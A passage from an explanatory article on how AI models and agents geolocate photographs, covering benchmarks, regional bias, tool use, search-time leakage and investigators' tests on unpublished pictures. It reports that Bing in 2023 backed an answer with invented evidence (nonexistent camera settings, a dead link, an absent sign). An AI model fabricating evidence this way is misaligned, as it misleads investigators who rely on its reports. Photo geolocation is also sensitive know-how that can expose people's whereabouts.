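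Larger models make the same type of mistake. Di Gisi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a photograph of the harbour at Marzamemi in Sicily. With one prompt, it answered Tyre, in Lebanon, based on palm trees, a flat-roofed building with arches and warm evening light. With another, it chose a beach resort in Crete after mistaking a red building on an islet for a Greek chapel and misreading a boat's registration number. Nearly everything it listed was in the picture, but most of it could have been found anywhere from Spain to Syria.

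An investigator can reduce the risk of missing the right country by asking for several candidates. Bharadwaj and colleagues had each model rank five countries, and on the GeoGuessr screenshots Qwen3-VL-4B's list included the right one 88% of the time, while its first choice was right 75% of the time. Supplying the options is riskier. When the researchers told the models to choose from a list of every country in the Mapillary set, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B fell from 46.5% to 29.9%.

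The leading models now do better than these small ones but still make many mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found in November 2026 that, on 5,000 street images from the same Mapillary-based collection, Gemini-3.8-Flash named the right country for 66.4% and GPT-6.1-Sol for 57.9%. Even Gemini put about one in three of these scenes in the wrong country, a much higher error rate than its results on holiday pictures would suggest.

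### Differences between world regions

The first detailed study of regional differences in general models was *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang et al., February 2025). It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and two weaker open models on FairLocator, a benchmark of 1,200 Street View images from 111 cities. One part covered the ten largest cities in each of six countries. GPT-4o named the right city for 57% of the American images, 45% to 48% of those from Australia, India and Brazil, 24% of those from Russia and 22% of those from Nigeria.

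Naming the country was much easier, with 97% correct for the United States and 81% for Nigeria. In Nigeria, the errors were mostly in choosing the city. GPT-4o answered "Lagos" for 131 of 300 images, although only a tenth came from Lagos, and it never named Nnewi or Uyo. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in Brazil, where 60% of its answers were "São Paulo". In such cases the model has recognised the country and filled in its best-known city. An answer of "Lagos" with no reason specific to Lagos is best read as "Nigeria".

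The other part of FairLocator covered 60 large cities around the world. Averaged over the four models, accuracy at naming the city was 48.8% for richer cities and 41.7% for poorer ones. The gap by population was about twice as wide, with 52.4% for cities above 10 million people and 38.5% for those below. The abstract gives larger differences, 12.5 and 17.0 points, but these match the biggest drops for any single model. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the difference between rich and poor cities was less than one point. Regional differences were clearer. GPT-4o named the right country for 89% of the images from Western Europe, North America and Australasia and for 64% of those from Africa.

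All four models are now old, and some of the gaps have narrowed. Gemini 1.5 Pro named the right country for only 60% of FairLocator's Russian images, and the weaker models often gave Kyiv for Russian cities. Six months later, in IMAGEO-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were close to perfect at recognising Russia, North America and Australia. The two benchmarks used different images, so their results are not strictly comparable, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. Li and colleagues still found lower accuracy in countries that are less well represented online.

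*GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the studies that followed. One reported large drops in accuracy on African images, with guesses shifting towards richer countries. On EarthWhere, another benchmark, there were gaps of up to 42% between the best and worst regions. A study of South Korea found a similar bias towards cities, so the problem isn't only between rich and poor countries.

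Training data is the obvious explanation. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined which places captions mention for 20 everyday subjects, such as houses and roads, in three large public collections of captioned images, and found large disparities between regions. Developers have trained many open models on these collections. Companies such as Google and OpenAI don't disclose their training data, so the explanation is likely but unproven for their models.

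Niccoli and colleagues then tested whether a person in the foreground changes where a model thinks a picture was taken. A face or a style of dress is a shortcut cue, a feature that often appears with a place in the training data but isn't evidence that a particular photograph shows that place, since people travel. They took 329 real photographs with no one in the foreground, 47 from each of seven parts of the world, and used an image generator to insert people of seven apparent racial groups. The place stayed the same, so a model that relied on the scenery should have given the same answer.

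Inserting a person into a photograph reduced the share of guesses within 2,500 km of the true location by 16% to 47% across three specialised systems and four open general models. The general models lost less accuracy than the specialised ones. But when a general model's original guess was outside the region that the researchers associated with the inserted person's group, its new guess moved into that region 16% to 24% of the time.

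Adding a person also hides part of the view, and the generator may alter the rest. To separate these effects, Niccoli and colleagues covered the same area in the original and edited pictures and ran GeoCLIP, one of the specialised systems, on both. Adding a person had lowered GeoCLIP's accuracy at 2,500 km by 26.6 points, of which they attribute 8.5 to the hidden scenery, 0.7 to changes in the background, 8.4 to the face, and 9.0 to the rest of the person, such as clothing and skin. Traditional dress generally lowered accuracy further. The effect was also stronger in pictures without a landmark, where the model had fewer other clues.

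The main results don't cover any commercial models, and a generated figure added to a real street scene is not quite the same as a tourist who was there. Still, the experiment suggests a simple precaution for pictures dominated by one person. GeoCLIP placed 72.7% of the edited pictures within 2,500 km of the true location when the inserted people were blacked out, compared with 55.3% when they were visible. An investigator can cover the person by hand and run the model again. If the predicted location moves to another continent, the model was probably relying on the person.

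## Letting the model move around, search and use maps

An agent is a model that works in several steps and uses tools between them, such as web search, a map or a movable street view. *REVERSE* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes the full record of an agent placing a photograph of a round stone instrument. The model noted that the object looked like a sundial and ran a reverse image search on the whole picture. It marked five of the ten results as useful, and these identified the instrument as the Jai Prakash Yantra, at the Jantar Mantar observatory in Jaipur, India. The model then searched the web for the observatory's coordinates and gave them as its answer, which was 3.4 km from the recorded location. Since the identification was right, the error probably comes from the web page's coordinates or the photograph's geotag.

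Most agents repeat some version of this loop:

1. Observe the picture, often by enlarging part of it.
2. Form one or more candidate locations.
3. Choose a search, a map query or a new view that could confirm a candidate or rule it out.
4. Compare the result with the picture and revise the candidates.
5. Answer once one candidate looks good enough or the steps run out. Otherwise, go round again.

The third step can locate pictures with almost no geographic clues. In *SpotAgent* (2026), an agent zoomed in on the amber-and-black striped shirts in a football photograph, searched for the kit, and identified a 2007 match between Wrexham and Boston United.

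The first guess strongly influences everything after it. Li and colleagues gave an untrained model, Qwen3-VL-4B, a picture of a sculpture in Zuccotti Park, New York. Its first search returned the right park, but the model judged that the buildings looked more like Chicago. It searched again with a cropped picture, and a look-alike led it to the wrong city. An agent that has wrongly placed a street in Chicago will also search for streets there, and some of them will look similar. The final answer then comes with several pieces of evidence that all depend on the same mistake.

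### What each tool adds

In *Thinking with Map* (2026), Ji, Wang and colleagues tested three tools separately. They gave Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model from Alibaba, 2,500 recent street photographs from Chinese cities.

| Tool | Within 500 m | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 28.0% | 60.1% |
| Zoom | 1.5% | 26.5% | 53.6% |
| Web search | 1.8% | 29.3% | 49.7% |
| Maps | 16.2% | 28.1% | 44.6% |

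With maps, the model came within 500 m about fourteen times as often, but the share of photographs it failed to place within 750 km also rose, from 40% to 55%. The map tool finds a business by name and returns its position, which is far more precise than anything the model remembers. But the name may match a shop in another province, and the model then gives that shop's coordinates instead of a sensible guess at the region. Precise coordinates from an untrained agent therefore don't show that it has the right region. Ji and colleagues attribute the additional failures to noisy results like these, though unanswered photographs may account for some of them.

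Giving the model maps made it less accurate until it was trained to use the tools. On the 1,901 harder photographs, the share it placed within 750 km fell from 53% to 38% with maps, then rose to 67% after training. The trained model placed 12% within 500 m, or 15% when it ran four times and another model chose the best-supported answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, using Google's own search and maps, placed 4% within 500 m.

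That comparison favours the trained agent. The photographs come from AMAP, Alibaba's map service, and each centres on a place of interest, which is what the agent's AMAP search tool looks up. The "harder" label is also a problem, because photographs were given it when at least two of three other models missed by more than 10 km. *LocationAgent* (2026) argues that selecting test images with models builds the models' biases into the test, so it uses photographs that people have managed to place.

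Maps can also mislead when the photograph is old. If a shop has closed, the current map contradicts a correct reading of its sign.

Smaller models may gain very little from tools without training. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B zoom, image search and text search, the share of 2,997 Flickr photographs it placed within 25 km rose from 32.3% to 36.0%. But the model also gave usable coordinates for 83% of the photographs instead of 71%. Of the photographs with usable coordinates, it placed about 45% within 25 km without tools and 43% with them, so the gain may come entirely from answering more often. Training on 4 million geotagged photographs raised the share of all photographs placed within 25 km to 42.5% without tools, and further training with tools raised it to 48.3%. At 750 km, the version trained with tools did no better than the version trained without them.

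Reverse image search has the most uneven record. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, the 2025 agent study by Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-4o guessed the location of Street View images, then guessed again after seeing the top ten Google Lens results. Its mean error rose by 85%, from 793 to 1,470 km, and its median error rose from 197 to 368 km. The study also reports that country accuracy fell from 80% to 4%, which is hard to believe when half of the guesses were within 368 km of the truth. A formatting or scoring fault probably contributed to that drop. The increase in distance is plausible, though, because a random Street View frame seldom has a copy online and the search returns look-alikes instead.

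*GeoSearch* (Le-Duc, Nguyen-Son and Dao, 2026) reduces this risk with two filters. The first looks for distinctive points that the photograph and a web picture share, and accepts the search-based answer if at least 50 points match and half of them fit a single change of viewpoint. Otherwise, the second filter measures how well the photograph fits the proposed coordinates, and if the fit is poor, the system falls back on an answer it produced without the web. With both filters, the system placed 23.6% of a set of Flickr photographs within 1 km, compared with 10.1% for the fallback system alone. It still failed on scenes with similar structures in several places, and on pictures of people, food or ordinary scenery.

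Search also makes agents answer more often. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that rates a picture's difficulty and decides which tools to use. It sends the picture itself to search engines, because a written description loses visual detail. External clues cut the rate of "unknown" answers by more than half. Since the test counts "unknown" as wrong, some of the agent's gain in accuracy must come from attempting more photographs.

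### New views and GeoGuesser Bench

Looking around from the same spot is a safer way to gather evidence, since every new view shows the right place. In their agent study, Jay and colleagues let models turn and tilt a Street View camera and make five guesses. Between the first and fifth guesses, mean error fell by 28.1% for GPT-4o and by 30.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's median error fell from 226 to 140 km, but it identified the correct country only slightly more often (78% of the time, up from 76%), so it improved mostly by choosing a better spot within the right country. The smaller GPT-4o mini improved by 14.3%, all of it on the second guess. The study did not test whether models also improved when they guessed again from the same image, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new views.

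Mao and colleagues built a more varied test in 2026, in which the agent can also move along the street. GeoGuesser Bench has 282 tasks in an offline copy of Street View. The agent begins without a picture and must call a tool to see anything. It can turn, tilt, zoom and step to the next panorama. After 40 steps it gets one last chance to answer. There are three types of task:

- Coordinates (122 tasks): say where the starting point is. The researchers picked 80 of these locations, and 42 are rounds from the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cup finals.
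- Place naming (80 tasks): name the street, city, state or country.
- Object finding (80 tasks): find, read or count something that is out of sight at the start, such as the third-floor patios on a building.

The table gives the results for five of the 23 models. The last score column averages only the championship rounds in which the model scored above zero.

| | Championship score | Rounds at zero (of 42) | Score in the other rounds | Place naming | Object finding |
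|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 2 | 4,570 | 60.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,923 | 1 | 4,019 | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,815 | 7 | 4,578 | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,821 | 18 | 4,937 | 62.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 594 | 37 | 4,987 | 47.5% | 30.0% |

These include the best results among the 23 models: 4,352 points for coordinates, 62.5% for naming and 35.0% for finding. The test does not cover OpenAI's GPT-6 series, so the current best scores may be higher.

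In the same championship rounds, the two human finalists averaged 4,770 points when only the better of their guesses in each round was counted. That is higher than either finalist would have scored alone. Mao and colleagues call this average a reference point, not a matched comparison. The players had one minute per round, while the agents had up to 40 steps. But the players placed their guesses on an interactive map, and the agents had to produce coordinates without one. The 418-point gap therefore does not show how far the best agent is behind a single expert under equal conditions.

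The low scores need even more careful reading, because most of the zeros are missing answers. Across all models, 45.7% of championship rounds scored zero. In 20.7% of rounds the agent used up its steps without answering, and in another 19.0% it declined to answer before running out. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each left 37 of the 42 rounds unanswered, but Gemini nearly always ran out of steps, whereas GPT-5.2 declined to answer. An agent that rarely finishes needs a different remedy, such as a larger step limit, than one that answers with the wrong country.

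Walking was a poor use of steps when the task was to give coordinates. Mao and colleagues retested 13 models without the ability to move, and nine of them scored higher on the championship rounds, mainly because they ran out of steps less often. Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 4,646 points using a single panorama, and Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 1,698 to 3,939. Moving was more useful when the models had to find something out of view. Three of the four models that were best at coordinates moved eight or nine times per object-finding task, compared with about two or three times when asked for coordinates. The fourth, GPT-5.4, moved only three times per object-finding task and was among the worst at finding objects.

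A model's ability at one task is weak evidence of its ability at another. The rank correlation between coordinate scores and object finding was only 0.39. Models are also less accurate when they have to name a more specific place, as they were with single photographs. The five strongest models named the correct country in 81% to 89% of cases but the correct street in 27% to 45%, though there were only 11 street questions.

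Another experiment removed the top or bottom half of every view. Nearly all the models did worse, but the strongest lost much less. Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, GPT-5.5 kept 52% and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33%. The lost clues explain only part of the drop, because the models also spent steps tilting the camera towards the missing half and ran out of steps more often. Neither half was consistently more useful.

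When Mao and colleagues added web search, seven of the 13 models improved on the championship rounds but only four on the other locations. Kimi K2.5's championship score rose from 2,016 to 3,999, largely because it stopped declining to answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell to zero in all 42 rounds. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 200 points on one set and lost about 170 on the other. Web search changes whether an agent answers at all, but the results give little reason to think it makes a good agent more accurate on ordinary street scenes.

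Mao and colleagues classified the faults in 865 failed attempts by four models. On every task, 60% to 80% of the failures involved poor navigation, 14% to 35% involved misreading the scene, and 4% to 15% involved faulty tool calls. An attempt could have more than one fault. In one attempt, an agent counted the lanterns in front of it but left out those it had passed on the way. In another, the agent answered "Las Vegas Boulevard South" from the skyline instead of going to look for a street sign.

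The four models did not include the strongest ones, and one of the four, GPT-5.2, failed mostly by declining to answer. The paper's accounts of the labelling also conflict. According to the main text, people labelled 160 attempts and a model labelled the other 705, but according to an appendix, five annotators labelled all of them. The percentages are best read as a rough guide to where weaker agents go wrong.

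### Web search and longer reasoning

EarthWhere, the benchmark from *Where on Earth?*, shows more clearly when searching is worthwhile. The paper tests 13 models from 2025 and earlier on 810 images. For 500 panoramas, the model picks the country from four options, and the wrong options are usually neighbouring countries. The other 310 images are frames from YouTube and Bilibili videos in which someone works out a location, and for most of these the model must give a street, a town or coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, at 56.3%, and the best open model, GLM-4.5V, scored 34.7%.

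On the country questions, web search lowered accuracy by 1.7% on average and by 13.2% for GPT-4o. A panorama of an unmarked road contains little to search for. In one case, GPT-4o used the types of tree and fence to identify the country correctly without search, but with search it didn't use them and got the country wrong. More reasoning didn't help much. o3 gained 1.3% at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-5 lost between 1.5% and 2.5%.

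Search helped on the street-level images, which contain more detail. On the YouTube frames that required coordinates, GPT-5 placed 51% within 1 km without search and 64% with it, and o4-mini went from 27% to 53%. On the Bilibili frames, which are mostly from China, search made little difference to the share placed within 1 km, and no model got above 7%. For named places, search raised the average score from 72.2% to 76.9% on YouTube and from 21.4% to 22.8% on Bilibili.

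Moderate reasoning also improved the scores for named places, but the highest setting brought no further gain on average. Individual results varied widely. On the YouTube frames, going from medium to high effort raised o3's score from 79.7% to 90.1% and lowered GPT-5's from 83.1% to 75.6%. Percentages elsewhere in the study imply that only about 26 YouTube frames required a named place, so swings of this size are not surprising.

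EarthWhere also records agents that stopped too early. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right visual elements in one image and made reasonable assumptions, but ended its search before finding the coordinates. A user can sometimes fix this by asking the agent to continue from its best candidate.

### Inference or a published copy

If an agent finds the test photograph on a web page with a caption, its correct answer is no evidence that it could locate a new photograph. This problem is separate from training-data contamination because it happens during the test.

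Several of the results above could include such finds. The photographs in the *REVERSE* test come from Flickr, and Li and colleagues did not block Flickr pages, which may give the true coordinates. They saw no sign of leakage, though. Zhang and colleagues' agent searched for Flickr photographs and read the captions and metadata on the pages it found. EarthWhere's street-level frames come from public videos that reveal the location, so a search might find the video.

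GeoSearch allows a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Le-Duc and colleagues ran a version that used the web only when an online picture matched the test photograph point by point. It placed 19.9% of photographs within 1 km, compared with 10.1% without the web and 23.6% for the full system, so almost three quarters of the gain came from photographs with a matching view online. The matches may be other visitors' pictures of the same building or the test photograph itself, and the paper does not separate the two.

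Le-Duc and colleagues call their test "leakage-aware" because the system's stored reference pictures came from Mapillary, not Flickr. With that change, the fallback system lost nearly half of its accuracy at 1 km, but the full system lost almost none. This may mean that GeoSearch is robust, or that its web search found the Flickr pictures anyway.

Testing a model offline, as GeoGuesser Bench does, is the surest way to keep it from finding copies of the test photographs, but it also prevents the searches that a real investigator would make. Unpublished photographs allow a test with web access. Recent photographs are not enough if they are already online, because a search engine may find them even if they are too new to be in the training data.

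When testing an agent on published photographs, a tester can save every query and page and check them for leaks. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), a study of research agents in general, sorts leaks into web addresses that identify the benchmark, pages that give away part of the question's context, and pages that state the answer. A photograph test also needs to check for copies and crops of the image itself. The tester can then block the pages with leaks or copies and run the agent again. If accuracy drops sharply, the agent was relying on them. A stricter test would also block the same photographer's other pictures, as Jiang and colleagues did for reference databases. A fair report would give separate accuracy figures for photographs where the agent found the same image, a different picture of the same place, or neither.

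## Investigators' tests on unpublished photographs

To find out whether a model could help them, investigators test it on pictures from their own phones. These pictures have never been online, so an agent can't find a copy and a model can't have memorized a caption. Bellingcat has run four such tests since 2023, and a Chinese news site ran a similar one in November 2026. Anthropic's claim of nearly superhuman geolocation prompted the two most recent tests.

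Private pictures have other advantages. Testers know where they took them, whereas the geotag on a stranger's Flickr picture may be off by a street or more. They can also delete the metadata themselves and choose scenes like those they encounter in their work.

But an unpublished picture can still show a familiar place, and private albums reflect where their owners go on holiday. Di Gisi and colleagues used photographs from Europe and Mexico, and warn that their set supports no conclusions about performance worldwide. They also had to remove many pictures that contained personal details. Removing them was right, but it makes a test less like an investigator's casework, which contains many strangers' faces and number plates.

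Outsiders can't easily check a private test either. Readers have to take its difficulty on trust if the testers keep the pictures for another round. Publishing the pictures would let readers judge how hard they were, but later models may then train on them.

### From Bing and Bard to GPT-5

Dennis Kovtun, a fellow at Bellingcat, tested two early chatbots that accepted images, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, for its 2023 article *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* He gave them his own photographs of Edmonton and Ottawa without metadata, but told them the city and the date because investigators often already know the general area and need the precise spot.

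Bing and Bard did badly even with that help. One picture showed Edmonton's City Hall, which has a glass pyramid for a roof. Bing answered with a bridge about 1.5 km away, although the picture contains no bridge, and Bard gave no location at all. Both named the building only after Kovtun described the pyramid. For a shopping centre on the same square, Bing first gave the same bridge. Bard eventually chose a park and said it contained the "Edmonton Space and Science Centre", which does not exist. Neither chatbot could identify common logos. Bing mistook the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation's logo for Netflix's or that of Stack Overflow, a website for programmers.

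Bing came much closer on a street corner in Ottawa, with coordinates about 200 m out, within the 1 km threshold. But the evidence it gave was false. It listed camera settings for a file that held none, a Flickr album at a dead link and a sign for Parliament Hill that isn't in the picture. Since Bing already had the city, guessing a central landmark was enough to get that close. Kovtun concluded that a chatbot might at best point a researcher to an area worth a closer look.

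In the next round, in June 2025, the models also had to find the country and the city. According to *Saturday OSINT Special!*, a forum post about the test, Bellingcat's researchers gave 20 models 25 of their own holiday photographs, from every continent, and asked "Where was this photo taken?" Each model answered once per photograph, for a total of 500 trials.

The researchers used Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, as a control. With no copies of the photographs online, Lens could only match landmarks and similar scenes, so its results show how far an investigator could get with a familiar free tool. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high, did better than Lens. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) adds that they won "not by much" and that the other models did worse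 than Lens. The best model overall was o4-mini-high, which Bellingcat's 2026 article calls "GPT 4o-mini", the name of a different and weaker model.

Bellingcat repeated the test in August 2025 with newer systems, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Google's AI Mode, a search product that answers in text. It used 20 photographs, leaving out the five that the June article had published. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 10, where 10 meant an accurate and specific place, such as a neighbourhood or a trail, and 0 meant no attempt. A wrong guess therefore seems to have scored higher than no answer.

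AI Mode ranked first. GPT-5 was a "considerable downgrade" from o4-mini-high, according to GIJN's reprint of the article. For a photograph of a city street with skyscrapers behind it, o4-mini-high named the correct street, while GPT-5 Thinking named the wrong country. GPT-5 Pro, which cost €200 a month, did no better than o4-mini-high, though it was tested on only five of the hardest photographs. The full set of twenty photographs is too small to rank systems with similar scores, so the small gap between Grok 3 and Grok 4 could easily be due to chance.

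The 2026 results show that geolocation ability has improved since the article warned that it might plateau or even get worse. The testers still had good reason to worry. Within two months of the June test, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the option to choose o4-mini-high, the model that had won, and its replacement was worse at this task. Anyone who relies on one of these products could keep a few private photographs taken at known locations and retest the product on them after each update.

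### The Noordwijk photograph

A scorer and an investigator can judge the same near miss differently, as Test 25 of the 2025 tests shows. The photograph was of a hotel on the shore at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel just behind the dunes.

In June, most of the models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI named the right country but not the right town. Many identified the Ferris wheel in the photograph and answered Scheveningen, a better-known Dutch resort that also has one. This was a reasonable first guess, because a Ferris wheel by the North Sea narrows the search, but the dunes around the wheel were enough to rule out Scheveningen, where the wheel stands on a pier.

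In August, GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro gave a beach in France as the location. Google AI Mode correctly answered Noordwijk, the only system to do so in either round. It ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 but outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research in the August test, so a score for one product may not carry over to another built on the same family of models. The correct answer could also be luck, because it came from a single run and a system that has identified the Dutch coast has only a limited number of resorts to choose from.

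Scheveningen is about 17 km down the coast from Noordwijk. The table shows two distance scores for each answer, one of which is the logarithmic score invented earlier to illustrate Bellingcat's. For the answer "France", the distance used is to the nearest French beach, about 180 km away, because a more distant beach would score lower.

| Answer | Distance error | GeoGuessr score (of 5,000) | Invented logarithmic score (of 100) |
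|---|---|---|---|
| Noordwijk, within 100 m of the camera | 0.1 km | 5,000 | 100 |
| Scheveningen | 17 km | 4,943 | 55 |
| Nearest beach in France | 180 km | 4,432 | 35 |

The answer Scheveningen is wrong, but it counts as correct at the 25 km threshold and loses barely one per cent of the GeoGuessr points. An investigator who trusted it would compare the hotel with every building on the wrong seafront without finding a match. It may still be a good start, because someone who notices that the pier doesn't fit can try other Dutch resorts next, whereas the answer France would lead them to search the wrong coast.

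### Fifty-two photographs in October 2026

For the fourth round, Postma and Ramalho used 52 unpublished photographs, some harder than before, and asked for one set of coordinates for each. They tested commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, and Kimi models from Moonshot. They also tested GeoSeer, a paid geolocation service, and GeoCLIP, the specialised system from 2023.

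Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the 52 photographs within 25 km of the true location, and several placed at least 10 within 1 km. The set is too small to rank the three leaders reliably.

| Round | Photographs | What the models had to give | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A few, with the city and date supplied | Coordinates | Neither chatbot was reliable |
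| June 2025 | 25 | The place | o4-mini-high |
| August 2025 | 20 of the same 25 | The place | Google AI Mode |
| October 2026 | 52 | One set of coordinates | Opus, Fable and Gemini 4 Argon |

Only the two rounds from 2025 share photographs, and the scoring also changed, so this series can't be used to calculate how many times better the models have become. They have clearly improved, though. In 2023 a chatbot that already had the city's name could not recognise its city hall. Three years later the leading models usually got to within 25 km without being given any location, on a set that the testers had deliberately made harder.

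The systems seldom declined to answer. GeoSeer's fast version refused four photographs as "not suitable for geolocation", and Mistral Large 4 refused one for lack of information. Kimi K2.6 failed to give coordinates for another, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on one. Otherwise the systems always gave coordinates, although even a leading model placed up to half of the photographs more than 25 km from where they were taken. The coordinates had as many decimal places when the guess was bad as when it was good.

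Postma and Ramalho conclude that some models are extremely good at finding the general area but "none were close to being perfect" at finding the exact spot. This fits the figures, since a model that places 10 of 52 photographs within 1 km is off by more than that on the other 42.

An answer correct to within 1 km still leaves an investigator with an area to search. A circle with a radius of 25 km covers about 1,960 square kilometres, or roughly one part in 76,000 of the Earth's land, so a correct answer at that level greatly reduces the area to search. Going from 25 km to 1 km shrinks the area 625 times, to about three square kilometres, which in a city can still hold dozens of streets. To place the camera within 10 metres, an investigator has to shrink the area another 10,000 times by matching what is in the picture to what is on the ground. Bing's 2023 answer for Ottawa was 200 metres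 out and rested on evidence that did not exist, which shows why investigators can't skip this last step.

An error of 200 metres can reverse a conclusion that a missile hit one building and not the school beside it. Postma and Ramalho make the same point about military targeting, where a wrong location can lead to deaths.

The models already help most with speed. Under specific conditions, the best of them narrowed down a location faster than a person could. Bellingcat is also building tools for AI agents, and preliminary tests suggested that the right tools could improve general models further. The speed advantage fits a comparison that Bellingcat's Eliot Higgins made in April 2025, quoted by Willison, between a hand whisk and an electric one, which is quicker but still leaves the cook to check the result.

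### Ten photographs and six systems

A month after Bellingcat's report, *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (The Paper [澎湃新闻], 2026) described a smaller test by the outlet's fact-checking team. The team exported ten photographs from colleagues' phones, one each taken in Sweden, South Korea, Egypt, Spain, Kenya, the United States, Chile, the Gambia, Russia and Thailand. Some showed city streets and others natural scenery. The team removed the coordinates from the files and used the same prompt to ask every system for the location.

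Four of the six systems were public chatbots: the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-6) and Gemini (running Gemini 3), ByteDance's Doubao, and DeepSeek. The other two were GeoSeer and Geo-Sleuth, an open-source geolocation tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test therefore measures what an ordinary user gets more than what the best available models can do. Gemini did poorly in this test but was among the leaders in Bellingcat's, which used the newer Gemini 4 Argon.

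ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km and Geo-Sleuth 0.63 km. Each placed six photographs within 1 km and seven within 25 km. GeoSeer and Doubao were less precise on most of the photographs but came first and second on total GeoGuessr score.

The size of ChatGPT's worst errors affects its total score but not its median error. An error of 20 km loses only 67 of the 5,000 points available for a photograph, while an error of 8,000 km loses nearly all of them, about as many as 20 km errors on 75 photographs. GeoSeer and Doubao lost a few points on many photographs but avoided enough of the very large errors to score higher overall than ChatGPT.

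The Paper ran each photograph only once and says that its results may be partly random. With only ten photographs, a single answer can also change a result greatly. Gemini's median error was 259 km, though it placed five photographs within 25 km. The median of ten errors is halfway between the fifth and sixth smallest, so the sixth must have been about 500 km, and no answer was off by close to 259 km. If Gemini had placed one more photograph within 25 km, its median error would have been below 25 km. ChatGPT placed six of the ten photographs within 1 km, but the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 31% to 83%.

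The Paper also compares ChatGPT with GeoGuessr's champions, but that comparison has the same weakness as Anthropic's.

Investigators use private pictures because an AI model may have had earlier exposure to public ones. GeoSeer, for example, claims to place 67% of the public Flickr set IM2GPS3k within 1 km, while GPT-4.1 placed 19.1%. GeoSeer has not published its method in detail, so outsiders can't tell whether the high figure comes from better geolocation or from earlier exposure to the photographs. In The Paper's test, GeoSeer placed far fewer pictures within 1 km than within 25 km. In Bellingcat's test, a tool could be among the leaders by placing just over half within 25 km.

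### How the systems reached their answers

The systems seemed to work in different ways, judging by their own explanations, though these were not always reliable about which tools they had used. ChatGPT and DeepSeek tended to pick out a distinctive detail and search for it. Doubao and Gemini listed landforms, water and buildings, matched each one to a region and combined the results.

ChatGPT and Gemini started from different clues in the photograph of the Chilean coast. ChatGPT started from a pier and found a 2023 government decree on maritime concessions that mentioned a pier, a promenade, green space and a boathouse at Bahía Porvenir. Gemini started from the lens-shaped clouds, which form when strong, moist winds cross mountains.

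The decree is a far more specific lead than the lens-shaped clouds, which form near mountains all over the world. But many bays have a pier and a promenade, so the decree shows only that Bahía Porvenir matches the photograph. The Paper's fact-checkers use both approaches. They find searching quicker when a picture contains something man-made, and direct reading better when it has only hills, plants and a shoreline.

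The systems had an easier starting point when a photograph showed a shop sign. DeepSeek searched for the shop's name and followed the map link on its page. Doubao compared the sign and the street with pictures of the shop, and used a map to determine the location.

Geo-Sleuth follows a more explicit procedure, modelled on an investigator's:

1. It reads any metadata and text in the image, runs a reverse image search, and makes a list of candidate places.
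2. A program ranks the candidates by how well the clues support them.
3. One branch of the analysis uses the sun's direction, shadows, terrain, skyline and camera angle to work out possible positions on a map.
4. A second branch compares the photograph with satellite images and with street views from Google and Baidu.
5. The language model examines only the few best candidates.
6. The tool reports coordinates with an error radius, the supporting images and a confidence rating.

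This gives the user something to check, unlike coordinates alone, but it didn't make Geo-Sleuth more accurate than ChatGPT. The paper suggests that the tool struggles with landscapes that look alike in many places because it depends heavily on map and street imagery. That is plausible, but the two systems also ran on different OpenAI models, and a gap of 0.24 km between medians from ten photographs could easily be chance.

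Before the test, the fact-checkers ranked the photographs from 1 (easiest) to 10 (hardest) by how much information they could see in them. Number 1 showed a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a legible bus stop sign and a landmark, and number 10 showed a road near Lake Turkana in Kenya. After the test, they added up the six systems' scores for each photograph.

The systems did best on a photograph from Spain that the fact-checkers had ranked fifth. It earned 29,997 of 30,000 points, equivalent to an average error of about 140 metres. The Los Angeles street came seventh, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. That answer lowered its score by almost 5,000 points, a sixth of the maximum. A second run might have moved it well up the list, so the mismatch with the fact-checkers' ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Users still have reason to check the answer for a picture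 that seems easy, since anyone who could read the bus stop sign would have known that the street was not in Japan.

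## Working out when a photograph was taken

The investigators tested only whether models could tell where a photograph was taken. Testing whether models can tell when it was taken is harder because this involves three separate tasks, and a model that is good at one may be poor at the others.

| What to work out | Main clues | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Year or decade | Vehicles, phones, clothing, buildings, the look of the film or print | People keep old things, and filters imitate old film |
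| Season or month | Leaves, crops, snow, the height of the sun | Seasons differ between hemispheres, and snow can lie on a high pass in July |
| Hour | Length and direction of shadows, colour of the light | Cloud removes shadows, and sunrise looks like sunset |

Most clues to the year set a limit in only one direction. A photograph that shows a phone first sold in 2019 can't be from 2018, but it could be from 2026. Clues to the month and hour repeat every year, so they don't help identify the year.

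### Dating by the sun

A vertical object and its shadow on level ground form a right-angled triangle. The sun's elevation h, its angle above the horizon, follows from

tan h = height of the object / length of its shadow
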